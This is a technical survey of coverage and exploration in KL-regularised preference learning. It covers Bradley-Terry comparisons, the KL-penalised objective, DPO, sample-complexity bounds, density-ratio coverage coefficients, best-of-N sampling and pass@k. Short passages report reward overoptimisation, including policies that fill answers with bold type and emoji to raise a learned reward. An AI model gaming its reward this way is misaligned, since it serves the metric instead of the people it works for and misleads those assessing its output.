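# Coverage and exploration in KL-regularised preference learning

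## Learning from comparisons with a KL penalty

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and a training algorithm then makes responses like it more likely. The method suits tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but most people can recognise one. It is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it became famous with the release of ChatGPT.

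Most versions of preference learning add a penalty for moving away from the model that training began with. The penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence from that starting model, hence the name "KL-regularised" preference learning. For a given reward and penalty, exactly one model is best. Whether a learner can find it depends on which responses were labelled. Coverage is the extent to which the labelled data include, or at least provide information about, the responses that the best model would be likely to produce. Exploration means deliberately labelling responses that ordinary sampling would miss.

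### Policies and comparisons

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token has a probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of these probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as an action, so its policy maps the prompt and the tokens so far to probabilities for the next token. It is often simpler to treat the whole response as a single action. A policy π then gives, for each prompt x, a probability π(y|x) to every complete response y. The model makes one choice per prompt and receives one score for it, which reinforcement learning researchers call a contextual bandit problem. The response does not determine the next prompt, so there are no later states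 to plan for, though multi-turn conversations fit this simplification less well.

This bandit differs from the textbook kind in having far more actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, and any dataset labels only a tiny fraction of them.

A comparison label consists of a prompt, two responses, and one bit recording which response the annotator preferred. To connect that bit to a reward, nearly everyone assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

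P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. If the two rewards are 1 and 0.5, the difference is 0.5 and the probability is about 0.62. The annotator picks the worse response 38 times in 100, so a single label is weak evidence. When Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, simulated 300,000 labels this way, 33.6% of them disagreed with the underlying reward.

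The formula depends only on the difference in rewards. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so comparisons cannot identify the absolute level of reward. They also provide little information about the size of large differences. A difference of 5 gives a probability of 0.993 and a difference of 10 gives 0.99995, and telling those apart would take hundreds of labels.

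### The penalised objective

Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually a model that developers have already fine-tuned on written demonstrations. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far another policy has moved from it. For one prompt,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

and the training objective averages this over prompts. It is zero when the two policies agree and infinite when π produces a response to which π_ref gives no probability at all. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, which π_ref produces 90% and 10% of the time. A policy that produces each half the time has a divergence of 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1), about 0.51. With real responses nobody can compute the sum, so training code draws responses from the current policy and averages log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over them.

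The objective is expected reward minus the weighted divergence:

J_β(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL weight β controls how strongly the objective penalises drift from the reference policy. (Some papers write γ for it, and others use η = 1/β.) Suppose that in the two-response example the common response has reward 0.5 and the rare one has reward 1. The reference policy has an average reward of 0.55 and no penalty. The even split has an average reward of 0.75 and a penalty of 0.51β. Its total is about 0.70 at β = 0.1, which is better than the reference policy's 0.55, but only about 0.24 at β = 1, which is worse. The target policy, π*, is the policy that maximises J_β. It has an exact formula, which reweights the reference policy towards high reward.

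### Why practitioners penalise drift

The true reward is unknown, so training maximises an estimate fitted to comparisons, which is reliable only near the responses that were compared. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a main reason for the penalty, which keeps the policy close to the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. The penalty also preserves variety, since an unpenalised policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) mentions a failure in which policies fill their answers with bold type and emoji because these raise the learned reward.

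Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the problem in a synthetic set-up. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised policies against the smaller models. As the policies diverged further from the starting policy, the larger model's score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that skip the separate reward model, and fitted the same type of curve to their win rates.

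In the 2022 experiments, runs with a KL penalty reached no higher true score at a given divergence than runs without one, and the penalty's effect resembled stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their training settings, but it fits the view in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that the penalty limits the damage a wrong reward can do without correcting the reward. The same paper notes that some recent large-scale training of reasoning models drops the penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the penalty gives no protection when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows.

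How far is it safe to move, then? That depends on the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues analysed a stylised model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, no method can improve the average reward by more than

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the chance that any given response is a candidate answer to the prompt at hand. The data term has a simple origin. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and about any other response the learner knows nothing, so the best it can do is pick the winner among those it has labels for. The best of many random draws improves very slowly with the number of draws. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data ceiling by only 38%.

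The paper's experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, followed the predicted curve closely. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the results support the claim that gains grow very slowly with data but don't establish the exact square-root form. It matters more here that the theory assumes whoever picks the pairs has no information about reward. The paper leaves adaptive collection, where earlier labels guide the choice of later pairs, as future work. Real rewards are also not independent across responses, and the learner can usually infer something about similar responses from a label on one.

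### Two routes from labels to a policy

The older route has two stages. In the first, developers take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number, and train it as a reward model on the labelled pairs. If y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss on each pair is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), the negative log-probability of the observed label under Bradley-Terry. According to Lambert, developers usually make only one pass over the data, because more passes overfit. In the second stage, the policy generates responses and the reward model scores them. The code subtracts β·(log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)) from each score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then shifts probability towards the responses that scored well after the subtraction.

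This second stage collects no new preference data. The policy produces new responses throughout, but a frozen reward model scores them, and no annotator sees them. If the reward model is wrong about some kind of response, sampling more responses of that kind will not correct it.

The second route is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced to avoid both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the policy on the labelled pairs with one loss:

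L_DPO(π) = −average over pairs of log σ( β·log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β·log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ).

The first logarithm measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the frozen reference policy. Multiplied by β, it acts as a reward for that response, called "implicit" because no separate model computes it. The second term is the same quantity for the rejected response. The difference between the two terms replaces the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula, and σ turns it into the probability of the label the annotator gave. The negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small.

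At the start, π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻, then with β = 0.1 the difference is 0.1·(log 2 + log 2), about 0.14. The predicted probability of the label rises from 0.5 to 0.535, and the loss falls to 0.626. Each pair's gradient is weighted by β times the probability, under the implicit reward, that y⁻ is preferred, so pairs ranked in the wrong order get the largest weights.

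The substitution is valid because each reward function has a single optimal policy under J_β, and this relation can be solved for the reward. The result is β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels. DPO and the two-stage route therefore have the same target π* given enough data and a flexible enough policy, but they can produce different policies when data is limited. The DPO loss has no term for responses outside the dataset, so their probabilities change only as a side effect of fitting the responses in it.

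### Where the responses come from

Both routes need labelled pairs, and there are three ways to get the responses in them.

In the simplest arrangement, the set is fixed. Developers draw two responses per prompt from the reference policy, have them labelled once, and train on the result. This was the default for years because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. The theory usually assumes that π_ref produced the responses, but *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes collection from a mixture of models as standard. Lambert reports that for two recent open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the preferred responses came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. In such cases, the coverage of those outside models matters rather than that of π_ref.

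The second source is fresh samples from the policy being trained. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which each round draws a batch of prompts, samples two responses to each from the current policy, obtains labels, and runs DPO on the new batch to produce the policy for the next round. AI annotators have made this affordable. Xie and colleagues call it passive exploration because the learner gets labels only for whatever the policy happens to produce, so a good response that the policy almost never generates may go unlabelled for a very long time.

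The remaining option is deliberate exploration, where the learner chooses or encourages responses because their labels would reduce its uncertainty about reward. It can do this by, for instance, adding a bonus to the training loss or selecting which pairs to send to the annotator. Projects often combine these options, for example by starting with a fixed dataset and collecting fresh labels later.

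### Counting labels

Theorists compare these options by sample complexity, which is the number of labelled comparisons a method needs before its policy π̂ is within ε of the best, so that J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ ε. A typical bound is of order C/ε, where C is a coverage coefficient that is small when the data contain plenty of what π* favours. Doubling C or halving ε doubles this bound. Without the KL term, the usual rate is 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples the bound. Zhao and colleagues proved that the KL penalty makes the 1/ε rate possible in contextual bandits and in learning from comparisons, provided ε is small enough.

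*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of such a bound. The learner has a fixed dataset, finite sets of S prompts and A responses, and noisy numerical rewards instead of comparisons. Rearranged to give the number of samples, the bound is of order S·A·C/(β·ε) when ε is below β, and S·A·C/ε² when ε is above β. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the first expression is a tenth of the second. This advantage shrinks as β decreases and disappears when β reaches ε.

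Such a bound gives how the number of labels needed scales with C and ε, but not the number itself. "Of order" leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so C = 50 and ε = 0.01 do not mean that 5,000 labels will be enough. The shorthand C/ε also omits the size of the problem, which here is S·A, and for a language model A is the 10^470 from earlier. The table version is useless at that scale, so other results replace the table with a measure of how rich the class of possible reward functions is, and assume that the true reward belongs to the class. The guarantee holds with high probability and does not cover a standard DPO run, because it applies only to the algorithm in the proof, which here deliberately underestimates rewards where data are thin.

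A bound of this kind covers even the hardest problem with a given C, so a particular project may need far fewer samples. But Ji and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, which means that for any algorithm, some problem with that C needs about that many samples. At least in their setting, a better algorithm cannot in general remove the need for extra samples when coverage is poor, but data with better coverage can.

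A practitioner with a reference policy, a KL weight and an annotation budget must choose which responses to have compared so that the learner can find the target policy π* from the labels. This is hard because π* depends on the true reward, which is unknown when collection begins, so the practitioner cannot know in advance which responses most need labels.

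## Working out which responses the data must cover

A practitioner who doesn't know the true reward can still use the formula for the target policy to work out how rare the important responses might be, and how much worse the final policy is if the data don't include them.

### The target policy and the cost of missing it

Take one prompt x, and let

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

which is the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the reference policy. Multiply each reference probability by exp(r/β), then divide by Z(x) so that the results sum to one. This gives a new policy:

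π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

To check that it really is the target policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β·log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β·log Z(x).

This is the relation behind DPO, with β·log Z(x) as the prompt-only term. Now let π be any policy at all. Its objective J_β(π) is the average of r − β·log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π. Substituting for r gives

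J_β(π) = E_π[ β·log(π*/π_ref) + β·log Z(x) − β·log(π/π_ref) ]

= β·log Z(x) − β·E_π[ log(π/π*) ]

= β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β·log Z(x) is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. So π* is the single best policy, its value is β·log Z(x), and any other policy falls short by

J_β(π*) − J_β(π) = β·KL(π ‖ π*),

averaged over prompts. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, traces this identity to papers from 2017 and 2020, and gives a version for tasks with many steps in which the divergence compares whole trajectories.

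The divergence in the identity measures distance from the target π*, whereas the one in the training penalty measures distance from the reference policy. Suppose a policy produces only responses from a set that holds a share m of the target's weight, and keeps their relative probabilities under π*. Its divergence from the target is log(1/m), so it loses β·log(1/m). At β = 0.02, a policy that misses 39% of the target's weight in this way loses only 0.01. The loss is small because every response has the same net value at the optimum, where r − β·log(π*/π_ref) equals β·log Z(x) for all of them. The data therefore have to support good estimates for responses that together hold much of the target's weight, but they don't have to contain every response the target favours.

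### How rare the important responses can be

Dividing the target's formula by π_ref gives the density ratio:

π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

For a given prompt, the ratio π*/π_ref depends on the response only through the reward, so the best response always has the largest ratio. A response that π_ref never produces also has probability zero under π*, and Ji and colleagues count its ratio, 0/0, as zero. The softmax layer of a language model gives every token some probability, so in practice the problem is responses that are possible but extremely unlikely. Small differences per token compound over a long response. If the target policy makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely than the reference policy does, the whole response is 1.1^100, or about 13,800, times more likely.

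If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then exp(r/β) is at most exp(R_max/β), and Z(x) is at least 1 because it averages numbers that are all at least 1. The density ratio therefore can't exceed exp(R_max/β). With R_max = 1, this bound is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 5 × 10^21 at β = 0.02.

The ceiling is usually far too high, because it assumes that the reference policy earns almost no reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the ratio by exp(r_max/β), where r_max is the highest reward available for the prompt, shows what actually sets its size. For that prompt, the largest ratio is

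C(x) = 1 / E_{y~π_ref}[ exp(−(r_max − r(x, y))/β) ].

Each response drawn from π_ref contributes a number between 0 and 1 to the average, and the number is smaller the more multiples of β its reward is below the best. If 5% of reference responses have rewards within β of the best, the average is at least 0.05/e and C(x) is at most about 54. At β = 0.02, that is about 20 orders of magnitude below the ceiling. C(x) also can't exceed one divided by the reference probability of a best response, because no policy can give a response a probability above 1.

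The same formula shows why a smaller β makes coverage harder. As β falls, every response short of the best contributes less to the average, so C(x) rises toward one over the total reference probability of the best responses. A rare response with reward 0.5 above everything else takes more than half of the target's weight once the odds of drawing it from π_ref exceed exp(−0.5/β). That threshold is a reference probability of about 0.7% at β = 0.1 and about one in 72 billion at β = 0.02. A learner can therefore ignore most very rare responses only when the penalty is strong enough to keep their weight in the target small.

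### A case with two responses

Xie and colleagues use an example with one prompt and two responses. The better response has reward 1 and the worse one has reward 0.5. The reference policy produces the better response with probability exp(−1/(8β)).

| β | Reference probability of the better response | Density ratio | Ceiling exp(1/β) | Shortfall of the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.082 | 12 | 4.9 × 10^8 | 0.334 |
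| 0.02 | 0.0019 | 518 | 5.2 × 10^21 | 0.374 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000037 | 268,000 | 2.7 × 10^43 | 0.375 |

At β = 0.02, the target gives nearly all its weight to the better response. Its reward is 1 and its penalty is 0.02·log 518 = 0.125, for a total of 0.875. The reference policy has no penalty, but its reward is 0.501, so its total is 0.374 lower. The identity gives the same difference: KL(π_ref ‖ π*) is 18.7, and 0.02 × 18.7 = 0.374.

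In this example, the reference probability of the better response shrinks along with β, which keeps the penalty for switching to that response at about 0.125. If that probability stayed at 0.0019 while β fell from 0.02 to 0.01, the density ratio would stay at about 518. The ratio therefore grows steeply in the table because the reference policy gives the better response less probability, not because of β alone. The smaller β keeps the better response worth switching to even when it is that rare.

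Samples from the reference policy would rarely reveal the problem. At β = 0.02, two draws from π_ref are both the worse response 99.6% of the time, and comparing two copies of that response gives no information about the better one. Xie and colleagues use this example to prove that online DPO can keep sampling such pairs for a number of rounds exponential in 1/β.

### From errors in the data to errors in the policy

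A learner with plenty of data still has some error in its reward estimate. Let r̂ be the estimate, Δ = r̂ − r its error, and π̂ the policy that maximises the penalised objective when r̂ replaces r. Call that objective Ĵ. Since Ĵ overstates the value of a policy π by E_π[Δ],

J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) = Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) + E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ]

≤ E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ],

because π̂ maximises Ĵ, which makes Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) zero or negative. Two kinds of mistake remain. The estimate may be too high on responses that the learned policy produces, or too low on responses that the target produces. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels, which is fortunate, since comparisons can't detect it.

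The data measure a different average. Let μ be the policy that supplied the responses. Fitting a reward to n labels controls the mean squared error on responses drawn from μ, which falls roughly as 1/n. (With comparisons this is the error after removing the constant for each prompt, and turning preference probabilities back into rewards costs another factor that is exponential in the range of rewards. Xie and colleagues describe that factor as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. It is separate from coverage.)

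The density ratio converts the error under μ into an error under the target:

E_π*[|Δ|] = Σ_y π*(y|x) · |Δ(x, y)|

= Σ_y μ(y|x) · [π*(y|x)/μ(y|x)] · |Δ(x, y)|

≤ C · Σ_y μ(y|x) · |Δ(x, y)|

= C · E_μ[|Δ|]

≤ C · √(E_μ[Δ²]).

The second line multiplies and divides by μ(y|x), which works only if μ gives some probability to everything the target produces. The third replaces each ratio with the largest one, C. The last holds because an average absolute error never exceeds the root-mean-square error. Statisticians call this argument a change of measure. If another model supplied the data, its probabilities replace those of π_ref in the denominator.

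In the two-response case at β = 0.02, suppose r̂ has a root-mean-square error of only 0.01 on responses drawn from π_ref. The better response makes up just 0.19% of the sample, so r̂ could be wrong by 0.23 on that response and the overall error would still be about 0.01.

The order of the steps affects the answer. The chain above, applied to both policies, bounds the shortfall by a multiple of C/√n, so it asks for about C²/ε² labels. Zhao and colleagues describe earlier analyses of this form in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. Squaring the error before changing the measure gives √(C·E_μ[Δ²]) instead, and C/ε² labels. Their own analysis uses the curvature that the KL penalty adds to the objective, and shows that

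J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · E_mid[Δ²],

where the average is over responses from the best policy for some reward in between r̂ and r. One change of measure now turns a squared error of order 1/n into a shortfall of order C/(β·n), which gives the C/(β·ε) rate, provided that C also covers the in-between policy. *PoEM* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of reinforcement learning from policies that already exist, contains a version with no coverage coefficient. If the estimate is within e of the true reward on every response, the loss is at most e²/(2β). An error of 0.05 everywhere at β = 0.1 costs at most 0.0125. The hard part is "everywhere", since samples from μ can't certify it for responses that μ hardly ever produces.

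The bound involves the learned policy as well as the target, and the learned policy is unknown before training. If r̂ overestimates a response that the data don't cover, the learned policy can shift towards that response. A cautious learner can avoid this by making r̂ low enough that Δ is never positive. E_π̂[Δ] then cannot increase the bound, and what remains is the error under π*. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, proved that the same method works for the squared error, with π* taking the place of the in-between policy. So whether the data must cover one policy or many depends partly on the algorithm.

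### What papers mean by coverage

Papers use "coverage" for at least five coefficients, whose values can differ by many orders of magnitude on the same problem. The table gives each one with π_ref as the sampling policy and omits the prompt from the notation. Π is the set of policies available to the learner, φ(y) is a vector of numerical features of response y, and V(π) is the covariance matrix of those features within a prompt when responses are sampled from π.

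| Coefficient | Formula | What it leaves out | Two-response case, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-policy ratio | largest π(y)/π_ref(y) over all π in Π and all y | which policies are any good | 518 |
| Single-policy ratio | largest π*(y)/π_ref(y) over all y | similarity between responses; where a careless learner might go | 518 |
| Feature covariance | smallest C such that C·V(π_ref) − V(π*) has no negative eigenvalue | the distance between the two policies' average features | 0.0000037 |
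| D² over reward functions | largest [r₁(y) − r₂(y)]² / E_ref[(r₁ − r₂)²] over all y and all candidate rewards r₁, r₂ | whether the true reward is among the candidates; which responses the target favours | 518 |
| Coverability | smallest value, over all distributions μ, of the largest π(y)/μ(y) over π in Π and y | how to obtain the best μ; π_ref itself | just under 2 |

#### Density ratios

The all-policy ratio is the most demanding. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) call it global coverage in *The Importance of Online Data*. If Π contains every possible policy, the coefficient is one divided by the smallest probability that π_ref gives to any response. With 10^470 possible responses, at least one has a reference probability of 10^−470 or less, so the coefficient is at least 10^470. It is this large mostly because of nonsense responses that no sensible policy would write. Even if the reference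 policy gives a perfect answer one time in three, which makes the single-policy ratio at most 3, the all-policy ratio is still at least 10^470.

Song and colleagues also define a local version, which counts only policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. This limit still allows very large ratios, because the divergence averages the log-ratio over a policy's responses, while coverage takes the largest ratio. For example, a policy with a divergence below 1 can give a tenth of its weight to a response that is 22,000 times rarer under π_ref. Measuring a modest divergence after training therefore doesn't establish that the data covered the responses the policy now produces.

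The single-policy ratio is what this subject usually means by the coverage coefficient C. As a maximum, it can depend on a single odd prompt. Suppose one prompt in a thousand has a best response with a ratio of 518, and on all the others the target barely differs from the reference policy. Then C is 518, though the average ratio over the target's responses is only about 1.5. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, define coverage as this average, E_π*[π*/π_ref]. It's enough for the change of measure, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

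E_π*[|Δ|] ≤ √(E_π*[π*/μ]) · √(E_μ[Δ²]).

An average can still hide a prompt where the policy fails badly, so the maximum is the safer choice when every prompt matters.

Both versions assume that the prompts in the data resemble the prompts in use. This can fail because a dataset of coding questions may cover the target's answers to those questions very well but contain no medical questions. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* drops the assumption. Its coefficient is the square root of the average ratio, computed over prompts and responses together. The coefficient splits into one part for the change in prompts and one for the change in policy.

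#### Features and reward functions

Density ratios treat every response as a separate unknown, even though a label on one response changes a reward model's estimates for similar ones.

The D² coefficient of Zhao and colleagues measures how strongly two candidate reward functions that nearly agree on the data can still disagree on some other response. If they can't disagree strongly, the data determine the reward even for responses that don't appear in the data. For comparisons, the paper uses a version that subtracts a constant for each prompt.

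For example, suppose each response has a score between 0 and 1, and its reward equals that score. The reference policy writes responses with score 0 about half the time and responses with score 0.9 about half the time. Once in a million draws it writes one with score 1. At β = 0.005 the target puts almost all its weight on that last response, and the density ratio is about a million. If the learner assumes that reward is linear in the score, the comparison version of D² at that response is its squared distance from the reference average divided by the variance, or 0.55²/0.45² ≈ 1.5. Labels on the common responses determine the slope, which gives the reward of the rare one. This works only if the reward is linear all the way up to 1. If the highest-scoring responses have a defect that lower-scoring ones lack, D² is still about 1.5 but the extrapolation is wrong, and only a label on a response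 with that defect would reveal the error.

The average of D² over the target's responses can also be larger than the single-policy ratio C. If rewards come from a lookup table with an independent entry for each prompt and response, D² at an entry is one divided by the probability of sampling it. Averaging over the target's responses gives the sum of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over every entry in the table. With S prompts and A responses, this sum is at most S·A·C, which is the source of the S·A·C in the bound of Ji and colleagues. When π* equals π_ref and both give every response some probability, C is 1, its smallest possible value, but the sum is S·A and the learner still has S·A separate numbers to estimate.

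Kim and colleagues measure coverage using feature covariance, for policies of the form π_ref·exp(θ·φ), normalised to sum to one. Their coefficient compares how much the features vary under the target and reference policies, direction by direction. It is never larger than the largest density ratio and can be much smaller. In the two-response case, the target is so concentrated that its features hardly vary, and the coefficient is 0.0000037. That would suggest excellent coverage, but the reference policy writes the important response only once in 518 tries. Kim and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the target's features vary by at least some minimum in every direction. Anyone who uses the coefficient on a real model needs to check this assumption, particularly at small β, where targets tend to be concentrated.

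#### The best possible data

All the coefficients so far are defined for a fixed sampling policy. Coverability measures how good coverage could be if the learner sampled from the best possible distribution. In the two-response case, let Π contain just the reference policy and the target. Drawing half the responses from each covers both with a ratio of at most 2, however small β is, whereas the single-policy ratio reaches 268,000 at β = 0.01. A gap this large means the problem is easy in principle but the reference policy is a poor source of data.

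The reward structure can also make good coverage possible. For rewards that are linear in d features, Zhao and colleagues note that some sampling distribution brings D² down to the order of d. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that in this kind of problem a method that explores deliberately needs on the order of d²/ε² labels, whatever the density ratio, while online DPO can need as many as the smaller of C and exp(R_max/β). Liu lets the learner request data about any action directly. His bound then doesn't depend on π_ref, but it grows in proportion to the number of actions, so it is too large to be useful for a table of 10^470 responses.

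The definition of coverability refers to a distribution but gives no method for constructing it. Sampling half the responses from the target policy works very well, but this requires already having the policy the learner is trying to find.

### Whether a better policy covers the target better

A natural plan is to collect data from the best policy available and hope that its responses resemble the target's. Huang and colleagues show that the KL penalty gives this plan some support. With rewards between 0 and R, and a policy π whose log-ratio to π_ref never exceeds R/β in size, they prove that

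E_π*[π*/π] ≤ 1 + κ(exp(2R/β)) · [J_β(π*) − J_β(π)]/β,

where κ(u) = (u − 1)²/(u − 1 − log u), which is roughly u when u is large. The left side is the average-ratio form of coverage, with π as the sampling policy. A policy with no shortfall covers the target perfectly, and coverage can't be far from perfect if the shortfall is small enough.

This follows from the suboptimality identity, by which the shortfall divided by β equals KL(π ‖ π*). Let w be the ratio π*/π. The left side minus 1 is the average of (w − 1)² over responses from π, and the divergence is the average of w − 1 − log w over the same responses. Dividing (w − 1)² by w − 1 − log w gives κ(w), which increases with w, and the assumption on log-ratios keeps w below exp(2R/β).

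This guarantee does not hold without the penalty. Huang and colleagues give the example of one action with reward R and several with reward R − 2e. A policy that always picks one of the slightly worse actions falls short by only 2e, but its coverage coefficient is infinite because it never produces the best action. With the penalty, a policy that puts all its weight on one action is penalised too heavily to be nearly optimal.

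The guarantee weakens as β shrinks. With R = 1 and β = 1, a policy that falls short by 0.05 has a coefficient of at most 1.5. At β = 0.1, the same shortfall gives a bound of about 240 million. In the two-response case at β = 0.02, the bound for the reference policy is of order 10^44, while the true coefficient is 518. Xie and colleagues remark that at small β the penalty neither automatically produces exploration nor meaningfully controls coverage. This is consistent with the theorem of Huang and colleagues, because its exponential factor makes the bound too large to be useful at small β.

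The same difficulty affects another result in the paper. Training offline on data from a good online learner gives an error that shrinks as 1/√T after T rounds, with no dependence on coverability, but only once the learner's shortfall has become small enough to offset that exponential factor.

Computing the shortfall requires the true reward, so Huang and colleagues suggest using win rates instead, which require only some extra comparisons. They prove a lower bound on the coverage coefficient that rises as a policy's win rate against a near-optimal opponent falls. A policy that almost always loses is therefore a poor source of data, but a moderate win rate is weak evidence of good coverage. In the two-response case, the reference policy wins 38% of its comparisons with the target, because annotators often prefer the worse response when rewards differ by only 0.5. At that win rate the lower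 bound is 1, which every policy's coverage coefficient meets, yet the reference policy needs about 518 draws to produce the better response once.

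## Measuring how often the reference model produces good responses

Nobody can compute the density ratio before collecting labels, because it depends on the reward of every response, sampled or not. Estimating C(x) from n responses drawn from the reference policy tends to give too low a value. This estimate comes from scoring the responses with whatever reward estimate exists and putting the scores into the formula for C(x), with the highest score as r_max. The highest-scoring response contributes 1 to the sum in the formula, so the average is at least 1/n and the estimate can't exceed n. In the two-response case at β = 0.02, there is an 82% chance that 100 draws all give the worse response. The estimate is then 1, the value for perfect coverage, although the true coefficient is 518.

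It is easier to estimate how often the reference policy produces a response that a person or program can recognise as good. For code and mathematics, an automatic verifier such as unit tests or an answer key can recognise good responses.

### Response coverage and the best-of-N bound

Let p(x) be the total probability that π_ref gives to the best responses to prompt x. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define response coverage as the average of its inverse over prompts:

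C_resp = E_x[1/p(x)].

For one prompt, 1/p(x) is the expected number of draws until the first best response, so smaller values are better. It is also an upper bound on C(x). If each response is either right (reward 1) or wrong (reward 0), then C(x) = 1/(p + (1 − p)·exp(−1/β)). With p = 0.02, this is 49.9 at β = 0.1, almost exactly 1/p, but only 2.6 at β = 1, where the target policy still produces many wrong answers. Response coverage also overstates the difficulty when rewards are graded. The single best essay on a topic may be almost impossible to sample even when essays nearly as good are common. Counting every response within β of the best as a success mostly fixes this problem, because C(x) is then at most e ≈ 2.7 times the inverse of the success rate.

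Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. It fails to return a best response only if all N draws miss, which for one prompt has probability (1 − p)^N. Since 1 − p ≤ exp(−p), this is at most exp(−Np), and since exp(−z) ≤ 1/z for any positive z, it is at most 1/(Np). Averaging over prompts gives

P(all N miss) = E_x[(1 − p(x))^N] ≤ E_x[1/(N·p(x))] = C_resp/N.

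If a prompt's best responses have total probability p = 0.02 under the reference model, then 1/p = 50. The exact probability that N independent samples include none of these responses is 0.98^N, which first falls below 5% at N = 149. The general bound on this probability, 50/N, does not reach 5% until N = 1,000.

The bound is loose here because it must hold for every mixture of prompts with the same average. Suppose a third of prompts have p = 1/150 and the reference policy always succeeds on the others. C_resp is again about 50, but drawing 149 samples per prompt now fails to produce a good response 12% of the time, and getting the failure rate below 5% takes 284 samples. A practitioner should therefore use the exact formula if p is known for each prompt, and plan for more samples if only the average is known.

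### Estimating pass@k

Response coverage is awkward to estimate directly, because a prompt with no successes in the sample gives 1/0. Most papers report pass@k instead, which is the probability that at least one of k responses succeeds, averaged over prompts. The standard estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex models. For each prompt, draw n ≥ k responses, count the c successes, and compute

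pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k)/(n choose k).

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k sampled responses that contain only failures. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups, of which 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.778.

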